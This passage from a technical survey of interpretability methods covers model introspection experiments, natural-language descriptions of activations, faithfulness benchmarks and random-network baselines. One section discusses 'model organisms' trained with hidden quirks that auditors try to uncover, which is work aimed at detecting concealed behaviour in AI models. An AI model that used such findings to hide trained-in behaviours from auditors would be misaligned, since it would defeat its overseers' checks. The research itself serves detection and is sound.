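1. The report is accurate.
2. It causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. This influence is internal and doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in this state before it reports it.

If researchers inject "love" and ask what the model is thinking about, it may say "love" only because the vector makes that word more likely. The fourth criterion excludes such answers. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, a question it cannot answer just by saying the injected word. He acknowledges that this provides only indirect evidence that the model meets the criterion.

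In another experiment, Lindsey kept the text the same and changed only the activations. He put the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model answered that it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer must have depended on its earlier activations, because the text contained no sign of the injection.

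The models usually failed to show these abilities. They may also have invented other details in their reports, such as a remark that a thought felt "overly intense". Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a lightly fine-tuned model detected up to 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of new concepts, with no false alarms.

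### A sceptical reply

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (May 2026) argued that results like these do not establish introspection. They require both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation *about* another internal state. For example, a circuit that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is unusually long could detect injections reliably, and its reports would depend on the model's internals. But it might only be reacting to the vector's length, as a thermostat reacts to temperature, without the second-order representation they require.

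Singh and colleagues apply this to the advantage that Li and colleagues found. An outsider has to learn to translate the kind of vectors that a model already computes with, so on their view the advantage comes from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The scores of the closely related Llamas, and the improvement from a better translation matrix, support this explanation for feature descriptions. It doesn't explain the result on hints, where there was no vector to translate. The likely explanation there is self-simulation, which Singh and colleagues accept would be privileged access but do not count as second-order computation.

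Singh and colleagues also examine two other kinds of evidence. One comes from earlier work in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict each sentence's group. Singh and colleagues found that a simple probe that used only the input words predicted the groups at least as well as the model did, so an outsider could recover the labels from the text without seeing the activations.

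The other experiment added a third condition to concept injection, called "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, without any direct change to its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had, but they also frequently described the gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the prompt" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual.

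This weakens the claim that models can tell that someone has altered their activations. It does not remove the evidence for privileged access, because normal and injection trials use the same prompt and differ only in the activations. Singh and colleagues agree that the injection test meets their first condition. They could not test the third condition on the Claude models that Lindsey tested, and they acknowledge that even a model that passed that test might not meet the second.

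According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raises the related objection that models can detect an anomaly but cannot reliably identify the concept, and often guess a common one. The fine-tuned model's 71.2% result suggests that training can at least partly overcome this.

Some positive evidence holds up better under the sceptics' controls. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose products for imaginary customers, using randomly assigned weights for features such as price. The training data never stated the weights, but the model's reports of them correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, and at 0.74 after training on accurate self-reports. The model could not have guessed random weights from common sense, and it reported them in separate conversations from its choices.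 However, it may have stored a fact about its preferences during training, without observing how it made any particular choice.

A later study, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), partly answers the claim that models detect only anomalies. It finds that the components that detect anomalies also help report signals that arise within the model itself. These results come from fine-tuned models, and the study leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

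For causal interpretability, whether a model's report involves second-order computation matters less than whether the report is accurate and depends on the state it describes. A model could explain a decision faithfully by simulating itself. But the word "introspection" suggests a general ability to inspect any internal state, which none of these experiments has shown.

### Putting activations into words

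Separate tools can also translate activations into words. One such tool, an activation oracle, answers questions about activations. For example, a user might select the activations from part of a conversation and ask whether the model thinks it is being tested. The user has to know what to ask, and the wording of the question can affect the answer.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Let $D$ be the copy of the model that describes an activation $h$, and $R$ the copy that rebuilds the activation from the description. In outline, training makes the reconstruction error small:

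$$\lVert h - R(D(h)) \rVert^2$$

The attraction is that nobody has to supply correct descriptions, but a small error doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose $D$ writes "France" for activations about France and "Spain" for those about Spain, and $R$ rebuilds both perfectly. Now let $D$ exchange the two words and let $R$ exchange them back. The reconstruction is just as good, although every description is false. More generally, for any reversible recoding $\pi$ of the descriptions,

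$$(R \circ \pi^{-1}) \circ (\pi \circ D) = R \circ D$$

Because the two copies start out with ordinary English, a complete exchange like this is unlikely, but smaller mistakes are easier to imagine. If $R$ ignores a detail, $D$ can get it wrong without increasing the error. $D$ might also add something that usually accompanies the true content but is absent here.

Even a true description may not explain the model's behaviour, because it doesn't show which parts of the content the later layers use. The description "a harmful request in French" could be true whether the network refuses because of the harm or because of the language. To explain the refusal, one also has to know which of the two, if changed, would change the answer.

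In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked Gemma-3-27B for a script introduction based on the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and the model wrote about the actor's secret charity work. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity story. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned philanthropy where Gemma wrote about it, but at the word "Crew" they referred only to a 1960s television programme, and none of them identified that word as the cause.

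Such descriptions may still suggest hypotheses to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published case studies in which the autoencoder had helped explain a behaviour, including one where a model answered an English prompt in Russian. They found that Claude Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the case studies as evidence that the autoencoder finds causes people would otherwise miss, though it doesn't show that the tool was useless.

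### Errors in the training labels

Training a model to explain itself requires labels from another method. If that method is systematically wrong, the model learns the same mistake. Self-repair is a likely example. Suppose researchers remove a component, a backup takes over, and the answer stays the same. They label the component "removing it changes nothing" and train the model on many such cases. The model will correctly predict the result of removal, but anyone who takes its reports as a list of the components at work in an ordinary run will miss the removed component.

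Random errors are less serious, because a model can learn the overall pattern despite them. In Li and colleagues' study, a simulator predicted feature activity slightly better from the trained explainer's descriptions than from the published ones (45.1 against 43.3). When Guo and colleagues made some labels wrong at random, their model's explanations still tracked its own behaviour if at least 70% of the labels were correct, but not at 60% or below.

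A model may also learn to produce the right labels without using the internal state they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* calls this a causal bypass and reduces it by intervening on the model during training. This makes the model's reports depend more on the internal state, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a correct report. If they score the trained model against labels from the same method that produced its training labels, a high score shows that the model has learned to agree with that method, including where the method is wrong.

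## Checking a measure when the true explanation is unknown

Suppose an explanation of why a model refused a request scores 0.9 on a new measure of faithfulness. The score is informative only if true explanations tend to score high and false ones tend to score low. To check this, a researcher needs some explanations already known to be true or false. Nobody has these for an ordinary language model, which is why the measure is needed. Researchers therefore test their measures on substitutes, such as networks built around a chosen algorithm or models trained not to reveal a chosen piece of information. Each substitute differs from an ordinary model in ways that can affect the result.

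### Networks with a planted algorithm

A compiler called Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs exactly that program, so the program is the true explanation. But compiled networks need not contain the backup heads and overlapping features that appear in trained networks, so a method could work perfectly on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones.

The InterpBench project instead trains networks to follow a circuit the researchers chose. *MIB*, the 2025 paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes one such network for the sentences about Mary and John. The paper scores each circuit-finding method by the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random connection outside it. Guessing should score about 0.5, though the benchmark's random rankings averaged 0.44. The best method, a fast approximation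 based on gradients, scored 0.81. Exact patching of each connection scored only 0.28, even though it found some of the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small.

*MIB* suggests two reasons for the uneven results of exact patching. The method is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which can miss interactions. The planted network may also be unusually well suited to gradient-based methods, and one such network is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

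### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most of the benchmark uses ordinary models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, whose true circuits nobody knows. It gives every method the same prompts and interventions, then compares the results on a private test set. It has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find variables.

In the circuit track, let $m(C)$ be the logit difference when the researcher ablates everything outside circuit $C$. Let $m(N)$ be the full model's logit difference, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with every component ablated. Faithfulness is then

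$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model −1.0 and the circuit 2.0, the circuit's faithfulness $f$ is (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75. Each method proposes circuits of many sizes. One measure averages $f$ over these sizes, with higher values being better, and the other averages the distance between $f$ and 1, with zero being best.

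The two measures have different purposes, because a circuit can outperform the whole model by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely. One method submitted later produced circuits in GPT-2 small with an average $f$ of 2.43. Such circuits help locate the parts that make the right answer more likely, but they describe the whole model's behaviour poorly.

The best circuit method overall was a version of edge attribution patching that computes gradients at several points between two prompts instead of at a single point. Circuits made of individual connections beat circuits made of whole components. Replacing activations with ones from a matched prompt worked better than replacing them with averages, which was expected because the benchmark also evaluates circuits with matched prompts.

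The variable track uses interchange intervention accuracy. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages averaged over layers. The last row comes from a 2025 contest based on the benchmark.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right option | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 | 50 | 38 |
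| Selected neurons | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Best later version with a non-linear step | 81 | 70 | 53 |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, which is disappointing because the method is meant to find more meaningful units. Distributed alignment search did best among the original methods, but it is the only one that learns its directions by training on the score the benchmark measures. *MIB* therefore treats it as a standard for methods that don't train on that score.

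*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the contest results. For circuits, averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the data. For variables, the non-linear step substantially raised accuracy on facts about cities. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible map may have learned the variable itself, so a higher leaderboard rank need not mean a better method.

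### Simulated systems

Researchers can test the scores on systems that people already understand. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. One is a simulated gas, whose accepted explanation is a law relating quantities such as pressure and temperature. Others include a 1970s computer chip simulated transistor by transistor, a population of predators and prey, and a transformer compiled by Tracr. Each system has a correct high-level explanation and deliberately broken versions of it, and the researchers checked whether more than thirty scores could distinguish the correct explanation from the broken ones.

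Only scores based on interventions were reliably low for broken explanations. Broken explanations often did well on scores based on matching outputs or on what a probe can decode. Interchange intervention accuracy also missed subtle errors, detecting them in only two of the six experiments designed to expose them.

A measure that compares only final outputs can miss an explanation's errors about intermediate steps. It can also miss errors if it doesn't test the parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation. Suppose an output equals $A$ according to the explanation, but the system computes $A$ XOR $B$, and $B$ is 0 in every test. Swapping $A$ always gives the predicted result, so only a test that changes $B$ can reveal the error.

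Méloux and colleagues propose a score called causal abstraction error, which covers both gaps:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\text{explanation under } do(\nu),\ \tau(\text{system under } do(\mu))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\nu$ is an intervention on the explanation's variables, $\mu$ is a matching intervention on the system, $\tau$ translates the system's state into the explanation's terms, and $D$ measures the difference. Some interventions also disturb the parts the explanation leaves out. The score detected all six errors, while a version without these disturbances missed two. On most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish a correct explanation from a broken one.

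Rare errors take more tests to find. In the Tracr experiment, the transformer ranked the numbers in a list, and a false explanation went wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a list of 15 numbers this happens once in 15 cases, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. If an explanation fails on a share $p$ of cases, about $3/p$ random tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, whatever the size of the network. If it fails on 1% of cases, 299 tests are enough.

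These results are good evidence against relying on interchange accuracy alone, but weaker evidence that the new score would work on a language model. The researchers designed the six experiments around failures that causal abstraction is meant to detect, and they supplied the correct translation $\tau$ themselves. In a language model, researchers would have to find $\tau$, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they could still choose one complicated enough to pass. Disturbing the leftover parts can also push a network into states that it never reaches in practice, so a true explanation may get a lower score because of how the network behaves in those states.

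### Models trained to hide a behaviour

As a substitute closer to practice, researchers train a real language model to have a hidden quirk. Such models are called model organisms, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. An investigator who doesn't know the quirk tries to find it with an interpretability tool, and the researchers check the answer.

The researchers know which behaviour they trained, but not how the network produces it. A tool could therefore correctly report that the model prefers Italian food and still give a wrong account of the mechanism.

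Even as tests of discovery, these models can give misleading results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might detect a quirk more easily in one model simply because that model displays it more.

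The results still depended heavily on the training method. The usual method is to train a finished model further on examples of the quirk. The researchers also introduced the quirk earlier, during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which should more closely resemble how real models acquire unwanted habits. Quirks from this stage were often among the hardest to find.

The researchers then trained 96 more models on the replies of models that already had a quirk or had been instructed to show one. An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for models trained on the replies of a model that already had the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary training examples of a quirk have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations,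 while another model's replies show the quirk in more normal text.

Other choices had less predictable effects. Mixing unrelated text into the training data is supposed to make a quirk harder to find, but across eight comparisons with the oracle it helped the investigator twice, hindered it twice and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks, tools and base models. By contrast, changing the order of the training data hardly mattered in the models with false beliefs about cakes, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be noise.

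The best results generally required comparing the altered model with the original, which an investigator of a real model may not be able to do. A tool's success on one model organism is therefore weak evidence that it would find an unwanted habit in a deployed model. A failure is also weak evidence that it would miss one, because these models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were harmless.

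*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes stricter requirements. A test model should show the behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and not be recognisable from unnatural prose or activations. According to the paper's comparison of earlier work, Szablewski and colleagues reported only how often the target behaviour occurred, as did a 2025 auditing study by Marks and colleagues.

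### Do metrics prefer the true explanation?

Researchers can create pairs of self-explanations in which one is true of a model and the other is false. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this by editing how models represent facts. For example, one copy of a model might be edited to represent Rihanna as a researcher, and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is true of only the first.

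A good metric should give the true explanation a higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs in which this happens causal diagnosticity:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(u_i) > F(v_i)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the metric, $u_i$ is the true explanation in pair $i$, and $v_i$ is the false one. A metric that assigns random numbers would score about 0.5.

They tested seven metrics on fact checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions. The metrics included inserting words into the prompt, testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the answer, and four methods from Lanham and colleagues for corrupting written reasoning. Each often failed to beat random scoring. Metrics that gave a graded score did better than those with only a yes or no.

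The result is worrying, but some of the failures may come from the test. As written, the formula counts a tie as a failure, which puts yes-or-no metrics at a disadvantage. The metrics also measure different things. Cutting written reasoning short, for example, tests whether the reasoning influences the answer. If a model can answer a question about Rihanna without any reasoning, neither explanation will influence its answer, so the metric should score them the same.

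The method also assumes that each edit makes the model answer for the intended reason. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, without changing any weights. A model told that Rihanna is a researcher may still use the stored fact that she is a singer. They also wrote most of the explanations themselves, rather than using the models' own, to make sure that each pair differed in the right way. The experiment shows that nobody should assume these metrics can recognise a true explanation, but it doesn't show that they measure nothing.

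### Comparing with a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested so many small regions that some passed by chance. The study became a well-known warning about failing to correct for the number of statistical tests.

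*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction can all produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. If a method finds a "sentiment representation" in such a network, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that the trained network represents sentiment.

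*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this for sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored each feature's description by how well it helped a language model recognise where the feature was active. In many settings, features from trained and random networks scored about equally well. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network a fresh random vector for every token, and scores fell to near chance.

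The descriptions from random networks may have been accurate. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a feature can respond reliably to one word and be correctly described as "active on the word 'city'". In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but this did not happen in the random networks. A high description score therefore does not distinguish what the network has learned from what was already in the text.

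The problem may extend to causal tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random autoencoders matched fully trained ones at probing and causal editing, according to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' summary in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score $T$.
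2. Give the network new random weights and apply the same method again.
3. Repeat the second step $B$ times, producing scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Calculate how unusual the original score is:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

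In one example, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of the language model BERT. All of them did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. Randomising the whole network tests whether learning mattered at all, while keeping the learned word vectors and randomising only the layers tests whether the trained layers added anything. In a Pythia model, the word vectors alone carried information about where places are on a map. Random layers degraded this information, and trained layers slightly improved it.

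*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that such a test is a low bar. Passing it rules out the hypothesis that the method would have done as well on an untrained network, but several incompatible explanations can all beat the random baseline.

### Error bounds for intervention scores

Researchers often report an intervention score as a single number, even though it comes from a finite sample of prompts. They may also check the score as results come in and stop when it seems good enough. If they check often enough, they will sometimes stop and report a score that is too high by chance.

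Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes error bounds that remain valid under this kind of checking. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers. The quantity of interest is then the average score over that whole population:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\ I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here $X$ is a prompt drawn from distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the measured average is within

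$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043, so a measured accuracy of 0.90 means at least 0.857.

To allow for repeated checking, Asiaee divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. After $n$ tests, the formula uses $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ in place of $\delta$. These values add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so the bounds hold at every stopping point at once. At 1,000 tests the margin grows to 0.095, so the same result supports only the claim that accuracy is above 0.805. A more elaborate method gives tighter bounds when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

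Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. This finds counterexamples faster but makes the plain average misleading. Suppose one type of intervention makes up 10% of the intended population and fails 40% of the time, while all others fail 5% of the time. The true failure rate is 8.5%, but if the researcher draws the difficult type half the time, the plain average rises to 22.5%. To correct this, the researcher can weight each result by its intended probability divided by the probability actually used. The weights are 0.2 for the difficult type and 1.8 for the rest, which brings the average back to 8.5%.

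Asiaee applied the method to circuits for the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, and to simplified versions of networks that read handwritten digits. The results confirmed some high scores, but some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. The results also depended on the choice of interventions. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5, and a bound for one does not apply to the other.

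The bounds cover only sampling error. A parasite feature that passes nearly every swap would get a high score with a narrow margin of error, because more data make the estimate more precise without making the explanation true. Random baselines and error bounds take little compute and are worth using, partly because they remove false findings that can be rejected without any argument about mechanisms.

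### Building the explanation into the model

Developers can build a model whose explanations are part of its computation, instead of searching for an explanation after training. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model that learns by filling in masked tokens.

Before the final matrix that produces the logits, Steerling has a module that represents the text in terms of concepts. An automated pipeline created more than 33,000 of these from millions of documents and labelled the training data with them. The logit of each possible token $y$ is an exact sum:

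$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation and intervention, if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
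- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the states that the intervention creates.
- **Interpretation:** the description of each variable is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the named variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The agreement condition is that

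$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \leq \xi$$

where $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the predicted change in the logit, $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change, and $\xi$ is the permitted error. Suppose an explanation attributes 1.2 of the logit of "Sorry" to a concept such as "drug overdose". It then predicts that removing the concept will lower the logit by 1.2. With a permitted error of 0.1, the observed fall must be between 1.1 and 1.3. For concepts in this module the prediction is exact, because the logit is simply their sum.

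The validity condition addresses the problem of unnatural states. An ordinary model may react to a missing word in ways that show little about the word's usual role. Steerling's training included masked text throughout, so one can test how much an input word matters by replacing it with the mask token.

On average, Steerling came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models also differed in data and design. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also had better interpretability scores. In the 8-billion-parameter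 model, the module makes up 4% of the parameters.

The loss of capability therefore seems modest at this size, though nobody has shown that it would stay modest in a frontier model. The larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only the final sum, which comes after the transformer has set how active each concept is. The sum can show that "drug overdose" raised the logit of "Sorry", but not why the network activated that concept for a harmless question about painkillers. Madsen and colleagues say that inherent interpretability, as they define it, doesn't make the whole model understandable.

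The labels also need checking. A variable labelled "sports" might carry information about gender as well. Its calculated contribution to the logit would still be exactly right, and removing it would have exactly the predicted effect, but a reader would misunderstand why the model gave its answer. Building the explanation into the model establishes what the variable does to the logit, but whether the label correctly describes the variable must still be tested, again without knowing the true answer in advance.
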